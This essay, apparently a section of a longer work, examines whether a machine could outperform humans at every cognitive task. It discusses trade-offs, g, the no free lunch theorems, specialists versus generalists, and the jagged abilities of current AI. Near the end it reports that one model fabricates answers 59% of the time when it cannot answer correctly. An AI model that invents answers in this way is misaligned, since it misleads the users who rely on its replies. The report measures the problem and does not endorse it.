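Biologists have imagined a creature, the *Darwinian demon*, that starts reproducing as soon as it is born, has unlimited offspring and never dies. If one existed, its descendants would soon crowd out everything else.

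No such organism exists, because growth, reproduction and survival all draw on the same limited supplies of energy and time. Suppose a fish has 1,000 units of energy to put into eggs. It can lay 1,000 eggs with one unit each, or ten large eggs with 100 units each, whose young are more likely to survive. Laying 1,000 large eggs would take 100,000 units. The compromise varies widely between species. A cod lays millions of tiny eggs and abandons them, while an elephant carries a single calf for nearly two years.

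A fish with 4,000 units of energy could lay 2,000 eggs with two units each and beat the first fish on both the number and the size of its eggs. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) note in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition* that animals of the same species often differ so much in their resources that such trade-offs are hard to see in the population. The fish with more energy is still not a Darwinian demon, since it too must choose between more eggs and bigger ones. The demon's impossibility shows that every organism faces trade-offs, but it doesn't rule out one organism being better than another at several things at once.

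### Trade-offs within thinking

Hoel's second premise is that intelligence resembles fitness. Thinking certainly involves trade-offs, which Del Giudice and Crespi organise around four properties of any natural or artificial system with a job to do. *Performance* is how well it does the job. *Efficiency* is how little time, energy and machinery it uses. *Robustness* is how well it withstands damage and noise, and *flexibility* is how wide a range of inputs it can handle.

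The most familiar trade-off is that people who hurry make more mistakes. Synapses (connections between nerve cells) that carry visual signals seem to transmit as much information as possible per unit of energy, although they could transmit more in total by using more energy. Specialising in one task can also make people worse at another. London taxi drivers, who memorise the layout of the city, were worse at learning new spatial information than bus drivers, who follow fixed routes. Insects that eat only a few foods usually choose them faster and more accurately than insects with broad diets, though not every study agrees.

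Many of these trade-offs involve efficiency, so a system with more time or energy can escape some of them. For example, statisticians often combine the predictions of hundreds of models, each of which is too easily misled by chance patterns in its data. The models' errors tend to cancel out, so the average is more accurate and more robust. This takes hundreds of times as much computation, which may be acceptable to someone with enough computers.

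Some trade-offs remain however much money is spent. A thermostat can respond more strongly to slow changes in temperature, such as the difference between day and night, but it will then amplify rapid ones. Engineers can prove that, for simple controllers of this kind, the gain in stability at low frequencies exactly equals the loss at high frequencies. The proof does not depend on the material, so it applies to silicon as much as to nerve cells and gives neither an advantage.

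Drug experiments suggest that people can have too much of a useful trait. In one experiment, modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, improved the performance of people with lower IQs but not of people with higher ones. In another, amphetamine helped weaker performers on a word-association test and made stronger ones worse. This is probably because too little focus lets attention wander, while too much keeps someone on an idea they should have dropped. The best amount depends on the task, so a mind that could adjust its focus for each task would lose little by being capable of more focus.

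Kaura expects artificial minds to switch their parts on and off as needed, which might make trade-offs that are permanent in people temporary in machines. People can already choose among ways of thinking, but only clumsily. If a good memory interferes with creativity, for example, a person can't turn their memory down for an afternoon to be more creative. A machine that could do this would still have to decide which parts to use. Del Giudice and Crespi describe brains as having the same problem, since mammals have one circuit that reacts to predators quickly but crudely and another that reacts slowly but accurately.

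Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, may have been harmed by that ability. He told the psychologist Alexander Luria that he had trouble recognising faces because their expressions kept changing. Perhaps he remembered too much detail to notice what stayed the same. But a computer can store every photograph of a face and also work out what the photographs have in common, so a perfect memory need not prevent generalising. Shereshevsky's difficulty may have come from how his brain remembered things.

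In his original essay, Hoel also cited savants, people with an extraordinary talent in one area and severe difficulties in others. Kaura replies that some savants function very well, which would be hard to explain if the talent required the disability. He suspects that savants' brains have developed in an unusual way that occasionally produces a talent but much more often does damage, because many more changes to a brain would harm it than improve it.

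### Why test scores rise together

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if skill at one kind of thinking usually came at the expense of others. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that the general factor, known as *g*, typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. Working memory is closely related to *g*, with an average correlation of 0.72.

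Other species show a similar pattern. In mice, *g* usually accounts for 30–40% of the variation, and mice with a high *g* also do better on separate tests of reasoning. In a study of 30 rhesus monkeys, it accounted for 48%. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports a similar pattern in pigeons. The evidence from chimpanzees is mixed. A study that gave chimpanzees and toddlers the same physical and social tasks found no single factor in either group, but a later study of 99 chimpanzees found one.

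It is not clear what *g* measures in these animals. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that it is a statistical abstraction that cannot show how a mind works or how it evolved. *g* may also have different causes in different species. According to *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, animals may rely more on learned associations where people look for rules. Burkart and colleagues describe one model in which there is initially no general ability, but separate abilities help each other develop during childhood, which is enough to make the scores correlate.

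Kaura takes the positive correlations as evidence against Hoel, and says that most mental abilities seem to support one another. But Del Giudice and Crespi explain how scores can rise together even when there is a trade-off. Imagine six people who each divide a fixed capacity between speed and accuracy:

| Person | Total capacity | Speed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Ben | 10 | 5 | 5 |
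| Cal | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Dee | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Eva | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Fay | 16 | 9 | 7 |

Ann, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eva and Fay could each become faster only by becoming less accurate. Among the first three, the faster person is always less accurate, and the same is true among the last three. Yet across all six, speed and accuracy are positively correlated (about 0.54), because Dee, Eva and Fay have more capacity to divide between speed and accuracy.

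So *g* undermines what Hoel infers from his claim that abilities trade off against each other, though it does not refute the claim itself. Dee, Eva and Fay are each faster and more accurate than Ann, Ben and Cal, even though all six face the same trade-off. The difference in capacity may have a physical basis. The brains of people with higher IQs tend to use less energy on easy problems, and Del Giudice and Crespi think this is probably because the fibres that connect parts of their brains are in better condition. Healthier fibres improve performance and also save energy.

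One finding does favour Hoel. People with high general ability tend to have more uneven scores across different kinds of test than people with low general ability. This might mean that trade-offs matter more near the top of the human range. Del Giudice and Crespi caution that the pattern could depend on features of human thinking that other animals and machines do not share.

### Inside the curve and on it

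A *trade-off curve* shows the best combinations of abilities that a given kind of system can have. Suppose that two abilities, x and y, must satisfy

x² + y² ≤ 100².

A system on the curve, where the two sides are equal, can improve one ability only by giving up some of the other. If a system at x = 60 and y = 80 raises x to 80, its y must fall to 60. A system with x = 30 and y = 40 is inside the curve, since 30² + 40² is only 50². It can double both abilities before it reaches the limit.

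Hoel's examples show at most that such a trade-off curve exists. His conclusion also requires humans to be on it or close to it. Kelly nearly says this when he asks what evidence there is that humans are not the limit of intelligence. Kaura answers that Kelly offers no evidence that they are. Neither side can directly measure how far humans are from the curve, because nobody knows its equation.

Humans could also be on their own curve while machines have a larger one, which would make it possible for a machine to be better at both abilities without making it likely. If more energy and faster parts raised the limit from 100 to 200, a machine could have x = 120 and y = 160, twice a human's 60 and 80. It could also have x = 195 and y = 44, which is better than the human in one ability and worse in the other.

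The requirement to beat the best person in every domain strengthens Hoel's point. Suppose that one expert has x = 80 and y = 60, and another has x = 60 and y = 80. Matching both requires 80 in each ability, which needs a limit of about 113. If the experts are instead complete specialists, with 100 in one ability and nothing in the other, matching both needs a limit of about 141. For n abilities, each with its own complete specialist, the limit must be 100√n, so a mind that matched a hundred such specialists would need a limit ten times the human one. Real experts are not complete specialists, and the real curve surely has another shape, but on any curve like this, matching the best experts in every ability requires a higher limit than the human one.

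A mind can also improve some abilities by giving up another. Suppose there is a third ability, z, and humans have x = 48, y = 64 and z = 60, which puts them at the limit x² + y² + z² = 100². A machine with the same limit that did not need z could set it to zero and raise x to 60 and y to 80, a gain of 25% in each.

### What holds brains back

Kaura's main reply to Hoel is that human brains are full of abilities like z, and of limits that come from being made of living tissue. Signals travel slowly along nerve fibres. The connections between distant areas that seem to matter most for general intelligence take especially large resources to maintain. Smaller, more densely packed nerve cells would help, but human ones are already close to the size at which random openings of channels in their membranes would set off false signals. A larger brain needs more food and gives off more heat.

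According to MIRI, the birth canal limited how large human brains could become, because a baby's head has to fit through it and widening it much further would have made it harder for women to walk upright. By contrast, connecting ten times as many chips is sometimes enough to give an AI ten times as much computing power. MIRI adds that modern transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than nerve cells can fire.

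Brains are also limited by what they evolved to do. Human reproductive success has depended heavily on getting along with a group. Kaura remarks that well-liked people can often rely on other people's intelligence instead of their own. Some habits of mind that help people in a group, such as a bias towards their friends' views, make them worse at working out what is true.

People also have to pool their knowledge by talking, which Kaura considers about the least efficient way to combine minds. Each person learns much that others already know. A machine could connect its parts directly and would not need to store the same basic knowledge in each one.

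More chips will not remove every limit. A reader of Kaura's post points out that some problems provably require a minimum amount of work, and that only so much can be learned from a fixed amount of noisy data. For example, any method of sorting a million names by comparing them in pairs needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. That minimum applies to people and computers alike, but a computer can make that many comparisons in a few seconds at most, while a person making one every second without sleeping would need about seven months.

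Hoel's argument is especially weak against Bostrom's speed superintelligence. Suppose engineers could copy the brains of the best mathematician, the best negotiator and every other leading expert into software, and run the copies a thousand times faster than the originals. Each copy would have the same strengths and weaknesses as the person it came from, but together they could do whatever the best humans can do by thinking, in a thousandth of the time.

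Hoel might reply that such a group is not one mind. He stresses how hard it is to build a large integrated system that performs many functions, and denies that a single brain or network could perform them all perfectly. This reply would not affect Bostrom's view, since he accepts collective superintelligences. A more serious difficulty is Kelly's doubt that copying human thought into another material would ever be affordable. Kaura agrees that such copying would be inefficient, but thinks a machine could solve the same problems without imitating a brain.

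Most of Kaura's reply concerns a narrower set of abilities than the definitions. Kaura uses "cognition" mainly for the skills needed to predict and influence the world more powerfully than humanity can. A machine that only has to be better at those skills can give up many others. Controlling a heartbeat and digesting food are easy to give up because they are not cognitive tasks that matter to anyone assessing the machine. Telling jokes and recognising old friends are harder to give up because people care about them. Under MIRI's "all capacities", a machine could not give up either, so it would need a larger curve.

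### When evolution leaves room for improvement

Bostrom himself has considered the objection from evolution, in work on drugs and other human enhancements. In 1999, for instance, researchers improved the memory of mice by making their brains produce more of a certain receptor. Nobody seems to have found the same change in wild mice. If the change is so useful and simple, it is odd that evolution has not already produced it.

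In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg turn this puzzle into a test. Anyone who proposes an enhancement should ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" (quoted in *evolution heuristic*, a reference entry on their method). If there is no good answer, the proposal will probably fail or have a hidden drawback.

They accept three kinds of answer. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, an online discussion of the test, calls the first two *changed tradeoffs* and *value discordance*. The first is that a compromise that suited our ancestors' surroundings does not suit ours. The second is that what evolution favours differs from what people want. The third is that evolution could not make the improvement, because it works by small steps from what already exists and cannot use every material.

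Bostrom and Sandberg designed the test for changes to human beings, but one can ask the same question about a mind that is better than a human one. If such a mind is possible, why did evolution not produce it? All three answers seem to be available:

- **Changed trade-offs:** the brain uses about 20% of an adult's energy at rest and up to 65% of a child's. When food was scarce, a brain that needed twice as much might have starved its owner. A data centre can simply buy more electricity.
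- **Value discordance:** proving theorems did little to help our ancestors have children, so evolution had no reason to make people as good at it as possible.
- **Lack of means:** evolution could not make transistors, and it could not take a brain apart and start again with a better design.

The answers are more convincing for some abilities than for others. Our ancestors did not need to multiply ten-digit numbers, and calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic. But reading faces, guessing what others intend and judging whom to trust have mattered to primates for millions of years, so value discordance gives much less reason to expect room for improvement in these skills. Someone who thinks machines can do better at them must rely on the other two answers.

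Passing the test removes a reason for thinking that humans are already as good as possible, but it doesn't show how much better a mind could be, or that one mind could be better at everything. Showing that would require knowing the shape of the curve or building the machine.

### Slow speech and social intelligence

A machine-learning researcher who reviewed Bostrom's 2014 book offers a different reason why no machine may ever be better than humans in every respect. People can think far more than they can say, and perhaps some of their abilities exist because of this gap. A machine that could share its thoughts freely might then be unable to match those abilities.

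The review compares how much computers and people calculate with how much they can communicate:

| | Calculations per second | Bits sent per second | Calculations per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 10 billion | 1 billion | 10 |
| Human brain | 1,000 trillion | 100 | 10 trillion |

If each result is 64 bits long, as is common in computers, this computer would need about 11 minutes to send the results of one second's calculations, and a person would need about 20 million years. The reviewer admits that the figure for the brain is a rough guess, and many computers now do far more than 10 billion calculations a second. But even if the brain figure is a thousand times too high, the ratio for humans is still 10 billion.

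From these figures the reviewer argues roughly as follows:

1. Because people can share so little of what they think, they have to guess what others are thinking.
2. Emotional intelligence may be a result of this need.
3. If so, it might be impossible to reproduce emotional intelligence in a machine that doesn't have the same limit on communication.
4. A machine that does have the limit would lose some of the advantages of being a machine.
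5. So it may be impossible for one machine to outperform humans in every respect.

The first step is plausible, since two people who could read each other's minds would have little use for hints or tact. The second step is a reasonable guess about evolution, and other researchers have suggested that human intelligence grew out of social life.

The third step is much weaker, because an ability need not depend on the conditions that gave rise to it. People learned to navigate by the stars because they had no maps, but a computer with a star chart can do it too. A machine that talks with people also faces the same limit, because however fast it can communicate with other machines, a person sends it only about 100 bits a second and it has to infer the rest. It would therefore benefit from being good at reading people, and it can learn from an enormous number of conversations.

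If the limit turned out to be necessary, engineers could impose it. Two programs that can exchange a billion bits a second can also exchange a hundred, and they could learn to understand each other at that rate before anyone gave them a faster connection. This weakens the fourth step, because a machine could keep the limit in one part of itself and do without it elsewhere, while humans can't raise their own limit to a billion.

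The review contains some evidence against its third step. It suggests that computers with enough personal data may already predict people's behaviour better than people can, using simple methods on a very large scale. Predicting behaviour is only part of emotional intelligence, but it is the part that slow speech was supposed to explain, and these computers don't have that difficulty when they communicate with one another.

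## The no free lunch theorems and the case for specialists

Hoel borrowed the phrase "no free lunch" from a set of theorems about search. According to the best known of them, all methods of searching for a good solution perform equally well on average across every conceivable problem. If this were also true of the problems people actually face, no machine could be better than humans at solving problems in general.

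### What Wolpert and Macready proved

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) considers a searcher who wants the best of many candidates, such as the shortest route for a delivery van. An *objective function* assigns each candidate a value, here the length of the route. In each query, the searcher picks a candidate and learns its value, then uses everything learned so far to pick the next.

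Take any two search methods, a and b, that never repeat a query. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, write the theorem as

Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))), summed over every possible objective function f.

- Y(f, m, a) is the list of values that method a finds in its first m queries.
- c is any rule that turns such a list into a score, such as the lowest value in it.
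- δ is 1 if the score equals k, and 0 if it doesn't.

For every k, the two methods score exactly k on the same number of functions, so they also have the same average score.

Suppose there are three boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1 in as few queries as possible. There are eight possible arrangements. One of them contains no 1, so every method opens all three boxes in vain. For the other seven, the table shows how many boxes a searcher has to open in three different orders:

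| Contents of boxes 1, 2, 3 | Order 1-2-3 | Order 3-2-1 | Order 3-1-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Every order takes 11/7 queries on average, or about 1.57. A cleverer searcher can't do better by adapting to what she finds, because every box she opens before succeeding holds a 0. In Igel and Toussaint's general formula, the average is (N + 1)/(n + 1) when n of N boxes hold a 1. With a million boxes and a single 1, every method needs about 500,000 queries.

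No search method therefore dominates another over all objective functions. If one did at least as well on every function and better on some, its total performance would be higher, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem requires a finite number of candidates and values. Wolpert and Macready point out that digital computers always meet this condition, since they store each number in a fixed number of bits. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that, except in a few extreme cases, no such theorem holds when candidates can be any real number.

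Wolpert and Macready ignore repeated queries, so their comparison leaves out one ordinary way of being a better searcher. Someone who keeps a list of the boxes she has opened will be faster than someone who forgets and reopens them.

The score depends only on the values found, so a method that takes a year to choose each candidate scores the same as one that takes a millisecond. Wolpert and Macready also exclude methods that look inside the problem. For example, a van driver can discard every route that starts with a particular two legs if those legs are already longer than the shortest complete route found so far.

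### When some problems are likelier than others

The condition that matters most for superintelligence is that every objective function counts equally. Suppose instead that there is a single 1, which is in the first box with probability 0.8 and in each of the other two with probability 0.1. Searching the boxes in the order 1-2-3 then takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 queries on average. Searching in the order 3-2-1 takes 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.7, more than twice as many.

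One method can even be better at every problem that ever comes up. If there is a single 1 and it is always in box 1 or box 2, only the first two rows of the table matter, and the order 1-2-3 beats 3-1-2 in both. The order 3-1-2 makes up the difference only in arrangements where box 3 holds a 1, which never occur. Similarly, a superintelligence could be better than people even if it were worse at a vast number of conceivable problems, as long as hardly anyone ever needed to solve them.

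Igel and Toussaint showed that all methods tie exactly when any two arrangements that differ only by a shuffle of the boxes' contents are equally likely. The probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 do not meet this condition.

If someone cares about only some of the arrangements and treats those as equally likely, all methods tie only when the set includes every shuffled version of each arrangement in it. For three boxes, 15 of the 255 possible sets meet this condition, and for four boxes, 31 of 65,535 do. A limit on how sharply values can change between neighbouring candidates also breaks the tie, because shuffling could put the highest value next to the lowest and break the limit. Many practical problems have such a limit. For example, swapping two neighbouring stops on a long delivery route usually changes its length only a little.

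*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) denies that the theorems are a reason to treat all problems as equally likely, but adds that unequal probabilities do not by themselves favour any particular method. For example, if the 1 is usually in box 3, searching the boxes in the order 1-2-3 is a bad choice. All methods also tie when their performance is averaged over all possible probability distributions instead of over all functions.

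Wolpert's most striking example is a scientist who tests several learning methods on data she has held back, then uses the one that did worst. Averaged over all conceivable problems, she does as well as a colleague who uses the one that did best. Nobody would choose her approach, but Wolpert says no one has formally stated what people assume about the world when they prefer her colleague's.

Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* that the real universe is a special case. For every possible universe in which an action earns $5, there is another in which it loses $5, but ours is far more orderly than one whose atoms are arranged at random. He also notes that human intelligence works in the real world, so no such theorem can rule out a machine that works at least as well. He does accept that some results of this kind apply to the real world, and counts among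 them the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion.

Human success shows only that the theorems permit human-level intelligence. A reader of Hoel's blog, The Intrinsic Perspective, goes further, pointing out that humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the theorems.

### Why learners need a bias

The same difficulty affects learning from examples, which is how modern AI gets most of its abilities. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate it with a toy version of evolution. Each creature has a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18, and each response is also a number from 0 to 18. One number comes up each day, and only creatures that respond with the same number survive.

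Suppose 4, 8 and 11 come up on the first three days. All the survivors have been right three times. But if the original population contained every possible set of responses in equal shares, only one survivor in 19 will respond correctly to a new number on the fourth day, the same as if there had been no selection. Past success is evidence of success on new numbers only if the population started with a bias, such as more creatures that follow simple rules.

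A learner can't get that first bias from experience, because finding out which problems to expect is itself a learning problem. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that life on Earth may have got it from chemistry, since molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

Neural networks seem to have a similar bias. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) measures the complexity of data, as Legg does, by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand have a program at least 11 bits shorter than the string. Real datasets compress much further, so they are very unlike the typical problem the theorem averages over.

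To see how widely the bias helps, Goldblum and colleagues trained a type of network designed for pictures on tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, with each column turned into a pixel. It predicted well, although the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. Untrained language models with random settings also favoured simple sequences. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a single flexible system with a preference for simple answers can work across many fields.

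*Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) reaches a compatible result using Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely data are spread over the possibilities. If the entropy is known to be small, the original no free lunch theorem for learning no longer applies. The number of examples that is enough to learn from then depends roughly on how many kinds of input are common, which can be far fewer than the number of possible kinds.

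In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) think appeals to simplicity explain less than they seem to. Classical theorems connect reliable learning with the simplicity of a class of models, roughly how few different patterns the class can fit. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem about the simplicity of an individual model. On their view, the claim that simpler models predict better is an assumption about the world that invoking Occam's razor doesn't prove.

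That is a fair criticism of the explanation, but it gives little reason to think machines won't overtake humans. Machines can benefit from the assumption as long as it is true. People rely on something like it too, so they would do as badly as machines if the world stopped having simple patterns.

### What Hoel's principle would need

Hoel accepts much of this. He writes on his blog that the theorems cover all possibilities without weighting them by how likely they are, and that he doesn't want to "rely directly on the math". He treats the theorems as one example of his broader principle about trade-offs, which he expects to apply more strongly in more varied and faster-changing environments.

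Without support from the theorems, this principle needs evidence of its own. That evidence would have to show losses on problems that are likely to come up, since being worse at a problem nobody faces doesn't matter. It would also have to show that the losses are large enough to leave the machine below the human level in some domain.

The principle would also have to hold as machines become faster or larger. The theorems compare methods that make the same number of queries, so they don't limit a searcher who can make more. Someone who can open two boxes at once finds a 1 at least as quickly, in all seven arrangements, as someone who opens one at a time. Hoel's evidence from narrowly trained networks doesn't meet these requirements.

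### The case for specialists

For engineers, a more practical reason to doubt general machines is that specialised ones may always outperform them. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly says people might invent a mind like a Swiss Army knife, which does many things acceptably but none very well. He thinks AI will follow the same rule as everything else people or evolution produce: "You can only have tradeoffs."

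Bostrom's superintelligence has to outperform humans, but it doesn't have to match the best specialized system at every task. Similarly, a Swiss Army knife is a poor saw but cuts wood better than bare hands. The knife saws poorly partly because it has to fit in a pocket. A larger general system could include a specialist for each task, just as a workshop can hold a full-sized version of every tool, though a workshop costs more and takes up more room.

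Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) develop the case for specialists much further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The group includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks. They want the field to give up artificial general intelligence as its goal, and they start by denying that humans have general intelligence.

People who call humans general may mean that an ordinary educated person can do a wide range of things, or that humans can train for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both claims circular, because each defines generality by what humans can do. Evolution equipped people to survive in the physical world, which is why walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess is much easier to program. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but Goldfeder and colleagues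 conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that beats him.

Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say that a human brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They suggest that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

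Both sides have a point. With enough paper and time, a person could work through a chess program's calculations by hand and play the same moves, but in a real game they would run out of time long before making the first move.

Goldfeder and colleagues then give several reasons to expect specialists to outperform generalists. A limited supply of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. Training a network on several tasks can make it worse at some of them, because the tasks compete for the same capacity or push the network's settings in different directions. This effect is called negative transfer. Planning can be intractable in arbitrary environments, but a system that deals with only a narrow range of them can exploit their regularities. They also cite the success of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program designed and trained specifically to predict protein structures.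 They think it highly unlikely that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry would beat a specialist at either task.

They propose *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, or SAI, as a better goal. Such a system can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can learn useful tasks that humans can't do, though they don't say how to decide which tasks are useful. They would measure SAI by how quickly it acquires new skills, since nobody could finish testing a complete list of skills. They expect progress to come from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of the world, and they warn against relying on a single design.

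The energy argument counts against a machine that must master infinitely many unrelated tasks. Bostrom's superintelligence only has to master tasks that matter to people, and many of those tasks require the same skills. A doctor who studies statistics for her research also gets better at interpreting her patients' test results. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure.

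They also use the no free lunch theorems to reject definitions of intelligence that cover every computable task, such as Legg and Hutter's. But the Legg–Hutter score gives simple environments more weight, so it isn't the equally weighted average that the theorems describe. A better objection is that strong performance across so many environments would take too many resources, but this argument doesn't depend on the theorems.

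The remarks about Carlsen make superintelligence look more feasible. If even the best human is bad at chess, much better play is possible, and a machine can surpass people while still being far from perfect.

A machine with SAI could learn to beat people at any human task. It would meet Bostrom's definition once it had learned to beat them at enough tasks by a wide enough margin, unless each new skill made it forget an old one. In that case, its owners could train a separate copy for each task, and the copies together might count as a collective superintelligence. So although Goldfeder and colleagues reject the word "general", they do not deny that machines could one day outdo people at everything people do.

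### Generalists that use specialists

In recent comparisons, neither general nor specialised systems have consistently done better. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They solved four and finished one point short of a gold medal, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days. In 2025, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary English within the students' time limit and reached the gold-medal standard.

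This is evidence that a general model can overtake specialists, though the two sets of problems differed and Google had given that version of Gemini extra training in mathematics. In chess, by contrast, OpenAI's o3, which won a tournament of eight general language models in August 2025, was far weaker than Stockfish, a specialist chess program that can run on a phone.

A general model that can use a computer doesn't have to play chess itself, because it can run Stockfish. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that a generalist might match a protein-folding specialist if it specialised internally, for example by sending each question to a dedicated part of itself. Some large models already do this. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as support for specialisation, but a defender of general AI could equally call the whole system a generalist. Bostrom's definition concerns how well the whole system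 performs.

A general predictor can include many specialists without losing much accuracy. Suppose it averages the forecasts of 1,024 specialists, starting with equal weights and giving more weight to those that have done well. The probability it gives to any sequence of events is at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the best specialist gives. If the penalty for each forecast is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened, the general predictor's total penalty exceeds the best specialist's by at most log₂ 1,024 = 10, however many forecasts they make. Over a million forecasts, that is at most 0.00001 per forecast on average.

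The generalist can be used without knowing in advance which specialist suits the data, but it has to run all 1,024 of them. The main drawback of its breadth is therefore the extra computing, which may be substantial if each specialist is a large model.

Choosing just one specialist is also easier than it sounds. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that if someone tested 100 million models on 20,000 examples and kept the best, there is a probability above 99% that its error rate on new examples would be within 3.4 percentage points of its test error rate. Testing all the models would again take a lot of computing.

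Ebtekar and colleagues extend the averaging method to a version of Solomonoff induction, an ideal predictor that no computer can run. Their version can also look up anything available to it. They prove that a rival can do substantially better only if its code contains information about the data that the ideal predictor lacks. Such information is an advantage that a specialist can keep even against a generalist with unlimited computing power.

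They imagine an AI that works at a computer terminal. With a few short commands it can install software or download a trained model, but it can't get someone else's private files or next year's share prices. A specialist trained on a hospital's unpublished records might therefore stay ahead of any generalist without access to them. A specialist that has to react within a millisecond, such as the controller of an electric motor, could also keep its advantage, because a generalist might not have time to call another program or model.

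People can use specialised programs too, so the comparison is fair only if both sides have the same ones. If a person and a general model both let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves, they play equally well. The model would have an advantage only if it was better at choosing programs, combining them or writing a new one when none would do.

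## How uneven the abilities of current AI systems are

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could do fairly well at draughts and on intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, he thought evolution explained why: sight and movement have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is much more recent. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

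A 2023 experiment found something similar within office work and popularized the phrase "jagged frontier". The frontier is the boundary between what AI can and can't do. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 management consultants to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing instructions for it. Some of the work involved developing and marketing a new product. Another assignment was a brand strategy case that required reconciling a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

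Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that, on product work, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher than consultants without it. But on a strategy case, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had an introduction to using it. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed a clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to trust its analysis.

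Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose the strategy case because they expected it to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary consulting includes such tasks, but not how common they are. Part of the harm came from misplaced trust. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a system that is very good on average can still be hard to use if nobody can tell where its weak spots are.

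### Strengths and weaknesses in late 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, and guided Claude's approach for much of the way. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

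Models of the same generation still make up answers. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, reported in November 2026 that when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59% of the time instead of declining. But the rate varies greatly between models, and the firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

Some models also sometimes get easy questions wrong. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) describes Humanity's First Exam, a Google DeepMind test of whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The standard is demanding, since a model that is right 99.9% of the time has only about a 90% chance of being right a hundred times in a row. Few people would do a hundred simple sums without a mistake either.

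FrontierCode 2.0, a test from the coding company Cognition, measures whether a software project's maintainer would accept a change written by an AI. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in its comparison, 49.1%. The model could still improve a lot, but the score doesn't show that it is worse than human programmers, because maintainers also reject many changes written by people.

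The College Fix's *‘Far from human level’* (2026) reports that in a study from the University of California, Berkeley, popular models scored below 25% on job tasks from more than 50 industries. The article appeared in July, before the newest models came out, and a low score on a hard test is hard to interpret without scores from people who took the same test.

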